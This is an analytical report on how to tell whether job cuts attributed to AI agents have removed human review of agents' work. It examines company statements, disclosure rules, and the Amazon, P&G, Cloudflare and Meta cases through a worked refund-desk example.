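# Job cuts attributed to AI agents: how to judge whether human review has really been removed

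## Agents, reviewers and what a job cut could show

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps without a person directing each one. Since 2024, companies have credited agents with replacing staff in customer support, operations, engineering and compliance. By August 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas had linked more than 180,000 corporate job losses to AI, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026). Some of the people who left did the work, while others checked it. When the checkers go, it becomes unclear whether anyone still reviews what the agents produce before it reaches a customer, a bank account or a live website. An announcement of 500 lost support jobs can include both groups in a single figure.

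The word "agent" has no settled meaning, as Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). That paper defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots because their language model does not control the sequence of steps. An agent works in a loop, in which it plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts until it has finished or needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an expense claim. The agent reads the receipts, sorts the costs and submits them. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the company's policy before it tries again.

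### A refund and the clerk who approves it

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy, decides that a refund is due and prepares the payment. A clerk then opens the case, looks at the customer's photograph and either approves the refund or sends it back. The shop pays only after the clerk approves. This example is realistic. OpenAI lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents, and lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person until the firm has more confidence in the agent.

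The clerk has a reviewer role, which means checking work done by other people or machines and being able to correct or stop it. The support employee who used to read the message and work out the refund had a producer role, which means doing the work itself. Many jobs combine the two. For example, a senior support worker may answer difficult customers and also check colleagues' refunds.

The power to correct or stop is the most important part of the definition. If the shop only tells the clerk about refunds it has already paid and cannot recover, the clerk is not reviewing them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, makes the same distinction, stating that when an agent commits an irreversible action before asking, the person has been notified but has no control.

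### How people check an agent's work

Approval before each action, as with the kettle, is only one arrangement. The shop could instead let the agent issue store credit at once and have the clerk review every credit at the end of the day, cancelling the wrong ones. The clerk could also check only a sample, say one refund in twenty. The agent could settle ordinary cases and escalate to a person any request that involves a large sum, suspected fraud or a customer it has repeatedly failed to understand. Or someone from outside the refund desk could audit the records every few months. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes approval beforehand, review afterwards and escalation as the common patterns. An audit can also cover the reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of the cases in which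 the person agreed with the machine, to find out whether the person was approving them without real review.

Firms combine different kinds of oversight. The Model Agentic AI Framework, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), recommends human approval at defined checkpoints, regular audits and real-time monitoring.

The evidence a job cut leaves depends on the kind of reviewer removed. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) borrows a distinction from the researchers Baum and Laux between a person in the loop, without whom the process yields nothing, and a person on the loop, who stands outside the process but can correct it. If a shop cuts the clerk who approves every refund, refunds stop, so it has to redesign the process, and the redesign leaves traces in settings, procedures and job descriptions. But a shop can cut a clerk who checks one refund in twenty without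 interrupting refunds, and nobody outside the firm would notice until the mistakes had piled up.

A firm can move from approval to sampling without being careless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and suggests that firms relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. An approval step also guarantees little. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many prompts stop paying close attention to them. They also want firms to keep the overseer separate from anyone who gains when the output goes through, which would rule out a clerk whose bonus depends on the number of refunds closed per hour.

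### What "unsupervised" means

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the approver level, the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or faces a consequential action that needs approval. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The scheme treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. Evidence that a firm's agent is capable therefore does not show that it runs unchecked.

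Agents operate unsupervised when their work takes effect without a person checking it first or routinely afterwards. This is close to the observer level, with two differences. First, the five levels describe the user's part while the agent works, so they leave out a clerk who samples yesterday's refunds each morning, even though that clerk does supervise the agent. Second, the "user" in this scheme may be another AI. If a second model approves refunds, it acts as the approver, but the refunds are unsupervised by this definition because no person has checked them. They may still be safer than refunds that a tired clerk approves without checking properly, but how good a check is and who does it are separate questions. Logs that nobody reads also do not count as a check.

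The term also fits kinds of work better than whole firms. If a shop has a clerk review refunds above $200 and nobody checks the rest, only those larger refunds are supervised.

### Four things that can change separately

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. The agent prepares half of the decisions, ten support employees prepare the rest, and five clerks approve every decision. The table uses invented figures to show what could happen next. Each later row shows a change from the first row, except the third, which shows a change from the second.

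| What the shop does | Decisions the agent prepares | Producers | Reviewers | Decisions a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Gives the agent every request and keeps the support staff for other work | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Then lays off the support staff | 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Lays off four clerks and has the fifth check a sample | 500 | 10 | 1 | 200 |
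| Pays small refunds automatically and keeps everybody | 500 | 10 | 5 | 300 |

Agent usage is how much a firm runs its agents, counted in sessions, tickets handled, code written or tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter their models). When the shop gives the agent every request, its agent usage doubles. When it lays off the support staff, it can truthfully announce that an agent has replaced ten people. In both cases, a person still approves every refund. But cutting four clerks reduces human checking by 80 percent without changing agent usage.

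Someone watching only layoffs would miss the change in the last row, where checking falls by 70 percent and no one loses a job. Changes like this have happened. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic switched the default setting in its coding agent in August 2026 from a person approving each action to an automated check.

The shop could also lay off four clerks and tell the fifth to approve all 1,000 decisions. The last column of the table would still read 1,000, but in an eight-hour day the time a clerk has for each refund would fall from about two minutes and 24 seconds to about 29 seconds.

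### Five reasons for a cut that a firm credits to AI

Most announcements invite people to assume that the reason is substitution, meaning that agents now do the departed staff's work at acceptable quality. If that were true at the refund desk, requests would keep arriving and the shop would settle them about as well and as fast as before, with fewer people.

An anticipatory cut is one a firm makes because it expects AI to do the work later. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports on a survey of executives about this practice. According to Tom's Hardware, over 600 of the roughly 1,000 respondents had made layoffs for this reason. Until the agent is ready, somebody still has to settle the refunds, so the remaining staff work harder, the queue grows or the service gets worse.

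A firm may also cut jobs to pay for AI, moving money from salaries to computing and software. Gartner, a research and advisory company, describes employers "slashing jobs in favor of AI investments" in *A CCO’s Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026). AI is a cause of such a cut, even though no agent has done any of the work of the person who left. By Gartner's analysis, AI productivity gains directly accounted for less than 1 percent of layoffs in 2025. This is a reason to doubt claims that AI replaced workers that year, but a weaker reason to doubt such claims about the more capable agents of late 2026.

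Two more causes have little to do with what agents can do. The firm may be undoing earlier over-hiring, which *AI washing* (2026), by the outplacement company Careerminds, lists among the real drivers of cuts that employers blame on AI. A shop that doubled its refund desk when online orders boomed in the pandemic might shrink it again with or without an agent. Or the firm may be moving the work to a contractor, a subsidiary or a cheaper country. If that work is review, the cut can be badly misleading, because humans still do the checking but on a different payroll from the one the announcement describes.

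AI-washing means attributing a job cut to AI when it was made mainly for other reasons, with over-hiring and relocation the clearest examples. Anticipatory cuts are harder to classify. TechSpot applies the term to firms that present layoffs as the result of AI tools that do not yet operate at scale, which would include many anticipatory cuts. It also cites Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who regards such layoffs as a strategic signal to markets. But a manager who sincerely expects the agent to take over next spring is not hiding another motive, and misleads people only if they announce the takeover as if it had already happened.

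Several of these causes can apply at once, and in large cuts they probably often do. Suppose the shop hired too many people in 2021, wants cash for computing in 2026 and has an agent that can handle simple refunds. It lays off eight people, three of them because of the agent. A manager asked whether AI was the cause could honestly say yes, so it is more useful to ask how many of the eight jobs each cause explains.

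### The two questions

A signpost is an observable event that should change an estimate of how far agents have moved towards working unsupervised. Growth in their use is an obvious candidate, because firms and AI providers can count it. The loss of reviewers is another, but is it stronger evidence than growth in use?

Usage figures measure how much agents do, not who reviews the result, and Anthropic's study shows that the two are only loosely connected. New users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users, which suggests that many had stopped approving each step and started watching instead. In traffic from business customers and other developers, 73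 percent of the agents' individual actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic cannot be sure of that share, because customers may review the work later, where it can't observe them.

However, a firm that cuts its reviewers may have handed the checking to contractors or to the remaining producers, or may have cut them for ordinary financial reasons. A press release would read the same whether agents had replaced the reviewers or the firm was just cutting costs. To tell the difference, an outsider has to look at who or what does the work afterwards, how well it is done, and whether the firm quietly hires again.

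Whether AI was the real reason for a job cut and whether people still review an agent's work are separate questions, so exposing a cut as AI-washing doesn't rule out unsupervised agents. A shop that sacks its clerks purely to save money, and credits AI to help its share price, may still have an agent paying refunds that nobody checks. Another shop may have replaced its whole support team with an agent, as it claims, and still have a clerk check every payment.

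## Reading the company's statement: wording, document and legal liability

The first step is to find the company's own words and note who said them, when and to whom, because news reports and layoff tallies often change the wording. On November 19, 2026, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) told investors that it would cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply jobs by 2030 as it automates its supply chain. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones account of the event, mentions automation several times but never mentions AI. Two weeks later, Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray and Christmas was citing P&G as a company that had tied job cuts to AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Automation in a factory or warehouse can mean robots and conveyor belts, which may not involve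 AI agents.

How to read the original sentence depends on its tense, what is being counted and the kind of document it comes from.

### Has replaced, is replacing, will replace

A company that says AI *has replaced* staff is making a claim outsiders can already check. The agent should be running, the work should still be getting done and the staff should be gone. *Is replacing* is harder to check because it is true from the first day of a trial to the last day of a five-year programme, so readers need to know how much of the work has moved so far. *Will replace* is a forecast, which when made is evidence only of what managers expect, or want others to expect, and a job cut based on it is an anticipatory cut.

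Many statements describe job cuts that are still planned and AI use that is already growing. In July 2026 the head of Allianz Partners said that the German insurer's travel insurance division would cut up to 1,800 jobs because of the growing use of AI, according to Reuters' *Allianz to cut up to 1,800 jobs due to increasing AI use* (2026). Growing use of AI does not mean that human reviewers have been removed. "Up to" also gives a maximum but no minimum, so a cut of 200 jobs would have been consistent with the statement.

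P&G's plan includes a number and a date, so people will be able to check in 2030 whether the jobs have gone, but it isn't evidence that machines already do the work. trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) reports that an earlier company filing put the staff in the affected areas at 52,000 people in 35 countries, and 20 to 30 percent of that number is 10,400 to 15,600. But the target includes contractors, whom a count of employees would normally leave out, so P&G may be able to meet part of it by ending contracts. As a second reason, the company described the cuts as part of a continuing effort to lower supply-chain costs, and Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, reports that it is tying $10 billion of planned savings to automation.

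The US insurer Allstate is a less definite case. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese round-up of November's layoffs, reports that Allstate is pursuing an AI efficiency programme and plans to reduce staff, but gives no number or deadline. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Thomas Wilson, told investors on November 4 that the company's AI assistant, ALLIE, "has been expanded to handle millions of service calls", with more capabilities planned for early 2027. That expansion does not prove that the planned job cuts will follow. "Handle" could mean solving the caller's problem, or just taking down a policy number and passing the caller to a person. If the planned cuts depend on the capabilities due in 2027, they are anticipatory, however many calls ALLIE takes today.

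### What the number counts

At the refund desk, the agent prepares half of the decisions and ten support employees prepare the other half. The shop could correctly announce that its agent does the work of ten people, even though nobody has left. Claims of this kind, such as the payments company Klarna's about the work of 700 human agents, express an AI agent's workload as a number of employees, so they describe how much the agent is used even though they sound like statements about jobs.

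Leaving posts unfilled cuts jobs slowly and quietly. If the shop stops replacing clerks who resign, it may go from five reviewers to two in a couple of years without dismissing anyone. The company may never mention it, or may count the three vacancies as jobs that AI made unnecessary. In the second case, an outsider needs to know whether the shop would have filled them without AI.

Layoff figures that count only employees can understate or overstate the loss of human review. A shop whose clerks work for an agency could end the contract, remove every human check on its refunds and truthfully report that it had laid off no employees. If it instead laid off its own clerks and hired an agency to do the checking, the figure would overstate the loss. P&G's target is therefore more useful because it includes contractors, as long as the company also counts them when it reports the result.

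Large employers often state job cuts as a number of "roles". A role can disappear while the person who held it moves to another team, so a cut of 1,000 roles may put fewer than 1,000 people out of work but still remove the checking that 1,000 people did. When judging whether human review has been lost, the work people did in those roles matters more than whether they stayed at the company.

### The document, and what a false statement costs

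An interview is the least risky place for a company to exaggerate. The speaker can be vague, the journalist may compress the answer, and courts tend to find that no sensible investor would rely on general optimism. The main consequence is embarrassment if the company starts hiring again.

A memo to staff has better-informed readers because, as David Shargel of the law firm Bracewell (2026) points out, employees tend to know how far their employer uses AI. He warns that blaming AI for layoffs can cause mistrust if staff have not seen it enter their daily work. So a memo that credits an agent with a team's work is more credible if the team's former colleagues do not dispute it. But most large companies now write such memos knowing that outsiders will read them, and many publish them the same day.

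On an earnings call, executives speak to investors and analysts, and a transcript survives. In the United States, the main antifraud rule for securities, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements of important facts in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. The rule can also apply to interviews and published memos, but a call is more clearly addressed to investors. Companies "can face serious repercussions", in Shargel's words, if financial regulators think they misled shareholders.

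Annual and quarterly reports carry the most legal risk. The chief executive and the finance chief must certify them personally, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. Lawyers go over the wording, so it is worth noticing when a claim an executive made in an interview is weaker in the filing or missing from it.

Suppose the refund shop is a listed company. Orders have fallen by a third, it lays off ten support employees, and it tells investors that an agent has replaced them. Investors would wrongly believe that demand is healthy and that the technology works. To win damages, they would have to show that the statement was false and important, that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also bring a case, and it has already acted against Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology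 company, over claims about how little its ordering system relied on people.

The statement's tense also matters. The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts if they label them as forecasts and include meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also protects a forecast when investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This protection does not apply to lawsuits brought by the SEC, but it makes "AI will replace these jobs by 2030" much safer to say than "AI has replaced these jobs".

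Legal liability also gives companies more reason to be accurate about some parts of a statement than others. Whether the agent was running in March, or how many people left, can be checked against records. The stated reason for a cut is much harder to prove false, because an executive who calls AI "a factor" is telling the truth even if AI accounts for only a few of the lost jobs.

The law gives outsiders little help in judging whether a company has removed human review. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 over silence only if it makes another statement misleading. A company that dismisses its reviewers therefore takes a legal risk if it advertises careful human review, but usually not if it says nothing about review.

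### Amazon's changing explanation

Amazon's layoffs of October 2025 and January 2026 show why it matters when a company made a statement and in which document. On June 17, 2025, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to staff about the effect of generative AI over the next few years: "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce". This is a prediction about total headcount, which a company can reduce by not replacing people who leave.

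On October 28, 2025, Amazon's head of human resources, Beth Galetti, announced a cut of about 14,000 corporate roles. In her published message, she described "reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources" towards the company's biggest bets. She also called the current generation of AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet", and gave this as a reason for Amazon to be leaner and faster. She did not say that agents were doing the work of the people who were leaving, though many readers took the cut to be AI replacing staff.

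Two days later, on the earnings call, Jassy said the cut was "not even really AI-driven, not right now" and attributed it to culture. He said Amazon had grown quickly and added layers of management, which had weakened the sense of ownership among the people doing the work. On January 28, 2026, Galetti announced about 16,000 more job cuts and repeated the October theme of "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy".

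Jassy's statements are mostly consistent because they cover different periods. In June he predicted that AI would shrink the workforce over several years, and in October he denied that it had driven one particular cut so far. Taken literally, the statements do not support a claim that agents had replaced 14,000 people by October 2025, let alone 30,000 by January. The denial deserves some weight because Jassy made it to investors, who might have welcomed the opposite answer. It is not conclusive, since a company facing public anger about AI and jobs has reasons to attribute cuts to culture instead.

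The explanation also does not show what happened to review. Managers approve spending, read designs and catch their teams' mistakes, so a company that removes layers of management may lose more checking than one that replaces junior staff with software.

### What employers write on an official form

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) rules require private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state to file a notice before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. The National Law Review reports that after a little more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026),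 published in December, also reports that no notice cited AI in the year after the change.

Over the first eleven months of 2025, by contrast, Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 54,694 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI. Geography explains some of the gap, but it would be surprising if none of those cuts were in New York. Either some employers publicly blame AI for cuts it did not cause, or some leave the box empty when AI did play a part, or both.

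Employers have good reasons to leave the AI checkbox on New York's WARN notice empty. In Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, whose company sells layoff-management software, says that blaming AI on the record carries "real reputational risk". The question is also unclear. When Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed the disclosure, the employment law firm Littler noted that employers had no guidance on how to present the information. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

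An honest employer could also leave it empty. If a firm dismisses people because it expects an agent to be ready next year, a manager could reasonably say that automation has not "contributed" to the layoff. A firm that lets posts lapse one by one never has a mass layoff to report.

An unticked box is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part, since employers may leave it empty whatever the cause. A ticked box would be stronger evidence that it did, because an employer has little to gain from ticking it. But the notice would only name a technology, and readers would still not know whether a person checks its output.

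New York's legislators have since tried to make employers disclose more. A January 2026 bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would amend the WARN statute itself to require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. In June both houses passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, which may require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August its sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it.

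Other states have gone further. Connecticut's law, which took effect in October 2026, extends layoff notices to cover AI. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on September 30, which takes effect in July 2027. The state will also have to publish a quarterly summary of technological job losses, which should make employers' answers easier to compare. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged, so employers may face no more risk from a careless answer than before.

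Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, on November 5, 2025, that would make such information available nationally. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Labor Department on how AI is affecting their workforce, including layoffs and new hires, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and three members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026. Giella still listed the Act among the bills before Congress in early December.

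### What each kind of statement can establish

| Statement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "AI has replaced these staff", in an annual or quarterly report | Executives accept serious legal risk for a claim about the present | Whether the staff did the work or checked it |
| "AI is replacing these staff", in an interview or memo | The company wants people to believe that a change is under way | How much of the work has moved |
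| "AI will let us cut these jobs by 2030" | A target that outsiders can check later | Anything about what agents do now |
| "Our agent does the work of 100 people" | Roughly how much work the agent processes | Whether anyone left, and who checks the output |
| A ticked box on a layoff notice | The employer accepts that automation contributed | How many of the jobs it explains, and whether review continues |
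| An unticked box | Very little | Whether AI played a part |

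## Identifying the roles cut: people who did the work and people who checked it

Once the wording of a statement is clear, the next step is to split the jobs it covers into producer and reviewer roles, then find out whose work the reviewers checked.

### Sorting the posts

Job titles are the quickest evidence to find but also the easiest to misread. "Auditor", "quality analyst" and "compliance officer" nearly always describe someone who checks work, while "specialist" or "operations manager" could describe almost anyone. It helps to ask what happened when the person objected. If the objection meant that a refund, a product launch or a code change had to wait or be undone, the job was a reviewer role whatever its title.

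Memos often name the teams affected, but layoff notices can be more exact. Under the federal WARN rules, an employer's notice to the state normally lists the job titles affected and the number of people in each. The rules apply only where enough people at one site lose their jobs, so a cut spread over many offices and home workers may barely appear in these notices.

An old advert for the lost job describes what its holder did, often in more detail than a memo does, and a new advert can show that the same work has returned under a different job title.

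Suppose the refund shop cuts 12 jobs, and its layoff notice lists eight customer operations specialists, three quality analysts and a payments manager. According to old job adverts, the specialists answered customers and settled refunds, the analysts reopened one case in twenty and reversed wrong payments, and the manager did some of both. The shop has therefore lost three reviewers and a manager who spent some time reviewing. If it advertises two months later for an "AI operations lead" to correct automated refunds, it is restoring some of that checking.

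### Whose work the reviewers checked

The significance of losing the three analysts depends on who was settling the refunds they reopened and what checks those refunds now.

| Who settles the refunds | Who checks them after the cut | What the cut is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Nobody | Unsupervised operation |
| Support employees | An AI | Trust in AI as a checker |
| The agent | A second AI | Unsupervised operation, with an automated check |

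If the analysts were checking an agent, its refunds are now unsupervised, whether nobody replaces the analysts or a second AI does.

When an AI takes over checking the work of a shop's support employees, a person still decides every refund and can be asked to explain it. The change shows that the shop trusts AI to spot human mistakes, but not that it lets AI agents pay customers unchecked.

But that arrangement can change without another reviewer losing a job. Once the checking software is running, the shop could give the refunds to an agent and lay off the support employees. An outsider would see only producers leaving, even though no human would be involved in the refunds anymore. Human involvement can also disappear gradually if the employees stay but let agents prepare more and more of their decisions.

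### Cloudflare's "measurers"

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their traffic, announced on May 7, 2026 that it would cut more than 1,100 jobs. *Building for the future*, an email to staff from chief executive Matthew Prince and president Michelle Zatlyn, said that the company's AI usage had risen by more than 600 percent in three months, and that employees from engineering to marketing ran thousands of agent sessions a day. It said the cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise" and did not specify which jobs would go.

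In Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held that afternoon, the finance chief, Thomas Seifert, said the workforce was about 5,500 and the cut was about 20 percent, across all functions. He said the company had cut very few of the salespeople who carry quotas.

In a Wall Street Journal article on May 20, Prince divided staff into builders, who make the product; sellers, who sell it; and measurers, borrowing from Peter Drucker's 1954 book *The Practice of Management*. *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the vast majority of those we laid off last week were measurers". The measurers worked in middle management, finance, legal, internal audit and revenue recognition. HR Reporter's *Who did I decide to replace with AI?* adds compliance and operations. Prince and Seifert could both be right, since a cut can reach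 every function and still fall mostly on one kind of job.

"Measurer" is a much wider category than "reviewer". Internal auditors test whether a company's controls work, so they belong in both. Revenue recognition staff check the sales team's deals against accounting rules to decide when a signed contract may count as income. Lawyers can hold up a contract. Middle managers check their teams' work, among many other things. But Prince also said that marketing was "teeming with measurers", and people who track campaign results rarely have the power to stop anything.

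Prince has not published a breakdown, so any figure for the number of reviewers is a guess. A company of 5,500 people would probably have a few dozen internal auditors at most, so the great majority of the 1,100 probably did something else. The claim is good evidence that Cloudflare cut some reviewers, but not a reliable guide to how many.

#### The case for replacing them

Prince argues that AI can now measure a company in more detail, and more consistently, than its best employees could. His most specific example is internal audit. According to HR Reporter, Cloudflare's auditors used to examine a handful of risk areas each quarter, and the company is moving to having AI audit every business risk continuously. Prince also says Cloudflare closes its books faster.

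Human checkers usually see only a small part of the work, which strengthens the argument. A less accurate AI can catch more errors if it reads everything. Suppose 40 of the refund shop's 1,000 daily refunds are wrong. A clerk who checks one in twenty will see 50 refunds, about two of them wrong, so about 38 wrong refunds will get past her even if she never makes a mistake. An AI that reads all 1,000 and recognises only 60 percent of the wrong ones will catch 24.

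Prince calls AI systems "tireless, independent, efficient and available". An AI doesn't get tired and rush cases, and it has no personal ties to the people it audits. A human auditor may worry about a promotion that depends on those people. The money a company saves on measuring can also go to engineers and salespeople, whom Prince says he wants to keep hiring because AI makes them more productive.

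#### Independence, and who checks the checker

In the refund example, the AI misses 16 wrong refunds a day. If those are a random mixture, the shop is much better off than before. But software tends to miss the same kind of mistake each time, and a customer or employee who discovers the gap can exploit it repeatedly. A clerk who picks cases at random is harder to predict. Her sample also lets the shop estimate how many wrong refunds the AI is missing, so a small human check is particularly valuable just after the shop starts using the AI.

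Auditors also use "independent" in a narrower sense than Prince does. The New York Stock Exchange, where Cloudflare's shares trade, requires listed companies to have an internal audit function that reports on risks and controls to management and the board's audit committee. An independent auditor can take an unwelcome finding past the executives to that committee. Somebody in the company decides which records an AI can read, what it should flag and who receives the results, even though the AI has no career to protect. If executives control those settings, they control an audit that is supposed to cover them too. Prince says the new system gives him better visibility into performance and talent than he has ever had, which may help him manage but doesn't show that the system is independent.

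The stock exchange's rule lets a company outsource internal audit but not abolish it. So someone is still responsible for Cloudflare's audits, even if no one reads most of what the AI examines. Prince's reported account leaves out who tests the AI, who follows up on its findings, and whether the audit committee still has its own staff to ask.

At Cloudflare, AI most clearly checks other AI in software development. Prince told investors that 97 percent of research and development staff use AI coding tools, and that autonomous agents review all of their contributions to production code. He called the reviewing agents a "tireless and uncorrelated set of eyes", but "uncorrelated" is doubtful. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent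 of the time. An agent that reviews code from a similar model may therefore miss the errors that model made.

Even here, if AI reviews every change, a person may still read it as well. Engineers are also the builders whom Prince wants to keep. So the best evidence of AI checking AI comes from engineering, where he doesn't claim to have cut the reviewers. The reviewer cuts he describes were in departments where people may still do much of the work. This distinction is getting less clear because finance and human resources staff now run agents every day, so an AI that audits their work is partly auditing those agents.

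#### Other reasons for the cut

The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe* calls the explanation likely AI-washing. Cloudflare's headcount rose from 3,682 to 5,156 in the two years to the end of 2025, and the company acknowledged in its annual report that rapid growth was straining management, operations and finances. In the first quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $62 million, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, fell from 75.9 to 71.2 percent. The Decoder also argues that greater use of AI doesn't prove that AI took over the work of 1,100 people.

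These are good reasons to doubt that AI explains the size of the cut, but they are not evidence that people still do the checking. Prince's description suggests that the company made the cut at least partly in anticipation of continuous audit, since he wrote, after the staff had received their notices, that the company was *moving to* it.

#### What has happened since

On its second-quarter call, Cloudflare (2026) reported a workforce of 4,700, about 800 fewer than at the end of March. Since the company was cutting more than 1,100, it had either hired around 300 people or still had some departing staff on its payroll. In May, Prince guessed that Cloudflare would have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026.

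The quarter's costs do not fit his account well. Companies normally record the cost of finance, legal and audit staff under general and administrative spending. That spending rose 20 percent, from $63.6 million to $76.3 million, while revenue rose 9 percent. Both spending figures exclude severance. If AI were cheaply replacing these departments, their cost should eventually fall. One quarter is a weak test, because many of the staff who were cut were still paid for part of it, and this category can also include legal fees and software.

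In the third quarter, revenue rose 39 percent from a year earlier to $782.5 million. MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) describes the company as growing while reducing costs, and reports that operating expenses were 55 percent of revenue, more than five points lower than a year before. Fifty-five percent of revenue is about $430 million, up from about $413 million in the second quarter, so costs fell only in relation to sales. dpa-AFX's *Cloudflare Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) reports a net loss of $34.1 million.

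Strong sales make it unlikely that the cuts badly damaged the service customers see. But sales are almost no evidence about the work of auditors or revenue accountants, whose missed errors can take years to surface. Cloudflare's regulatory filings are better evidence. US listed companies must disclose material changes to their controls over financial reporting each quarter, and the annual report for 2026, due early next year, should contain management's assessment of those controls and the outside auditor's opinion. If the auditor found a material weakness, meaning a flaw that could let a serious error into the accounts, that would be strong evidence against Prince. A clean opinion would help him less, because the controls may work only because of the remaining staff.

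Vacancies are also worth watching. HR Reporter says that Cloudflare had a record number of open positions after the cut, and that Prince expected to offer most of its 1,111 summer interns full-time jobs. If those jobs are in engineering and sales, he is doing what he said he would. New adverts for internal auditors would suggest that he cut too many of them.

### Meta's product-risk reviewers

Prince has described a system that Cloudflare is still building. At Meta, the dismissals came about five months after the automation.

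For years, Meta's product teams could not release a new feature until reviewers had assessed whether it might invade users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. In 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* described internal documents showing that up to 90 percent of these risk assessments would soon be automated. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision". The AI identifies the risks and sets requirements, and the team confirms that it has met them before launch. People no longer review every project by default, but they still review some, such as those that pose new kinds of risk or those whose teams request a review.

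AI took over spotting the risks, and at the same time the people who had built a feature took over confirming that it was safe to release. The second change would weaken the review even if the AI were excellent, because a product team gains from launching quickly. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises".

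Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Yet the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The protection offered by the exception for novel issues depends on who decides that a project is novel. If the product team decides by answering a questionnaire, it may treat a project as routine because it hasn't thought of an unfamiliar danger.

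Meta also told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. If people carry out those audits regularly, they still supervise the system, though more lightly than before. The audits would also provide the best evidence of whether the AI misses serious risks.

In October 2025, Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk and privacy teams. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists the affected groups as product risk program managers, shared services, and global security and privacy. These descriptions are more informative than most, but a program manager may organise reviews without deciding their outcome. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff that automation was producing "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", so the company needed fewer roles in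 some areas. He said human judgement remained critical for novel and complex issues.

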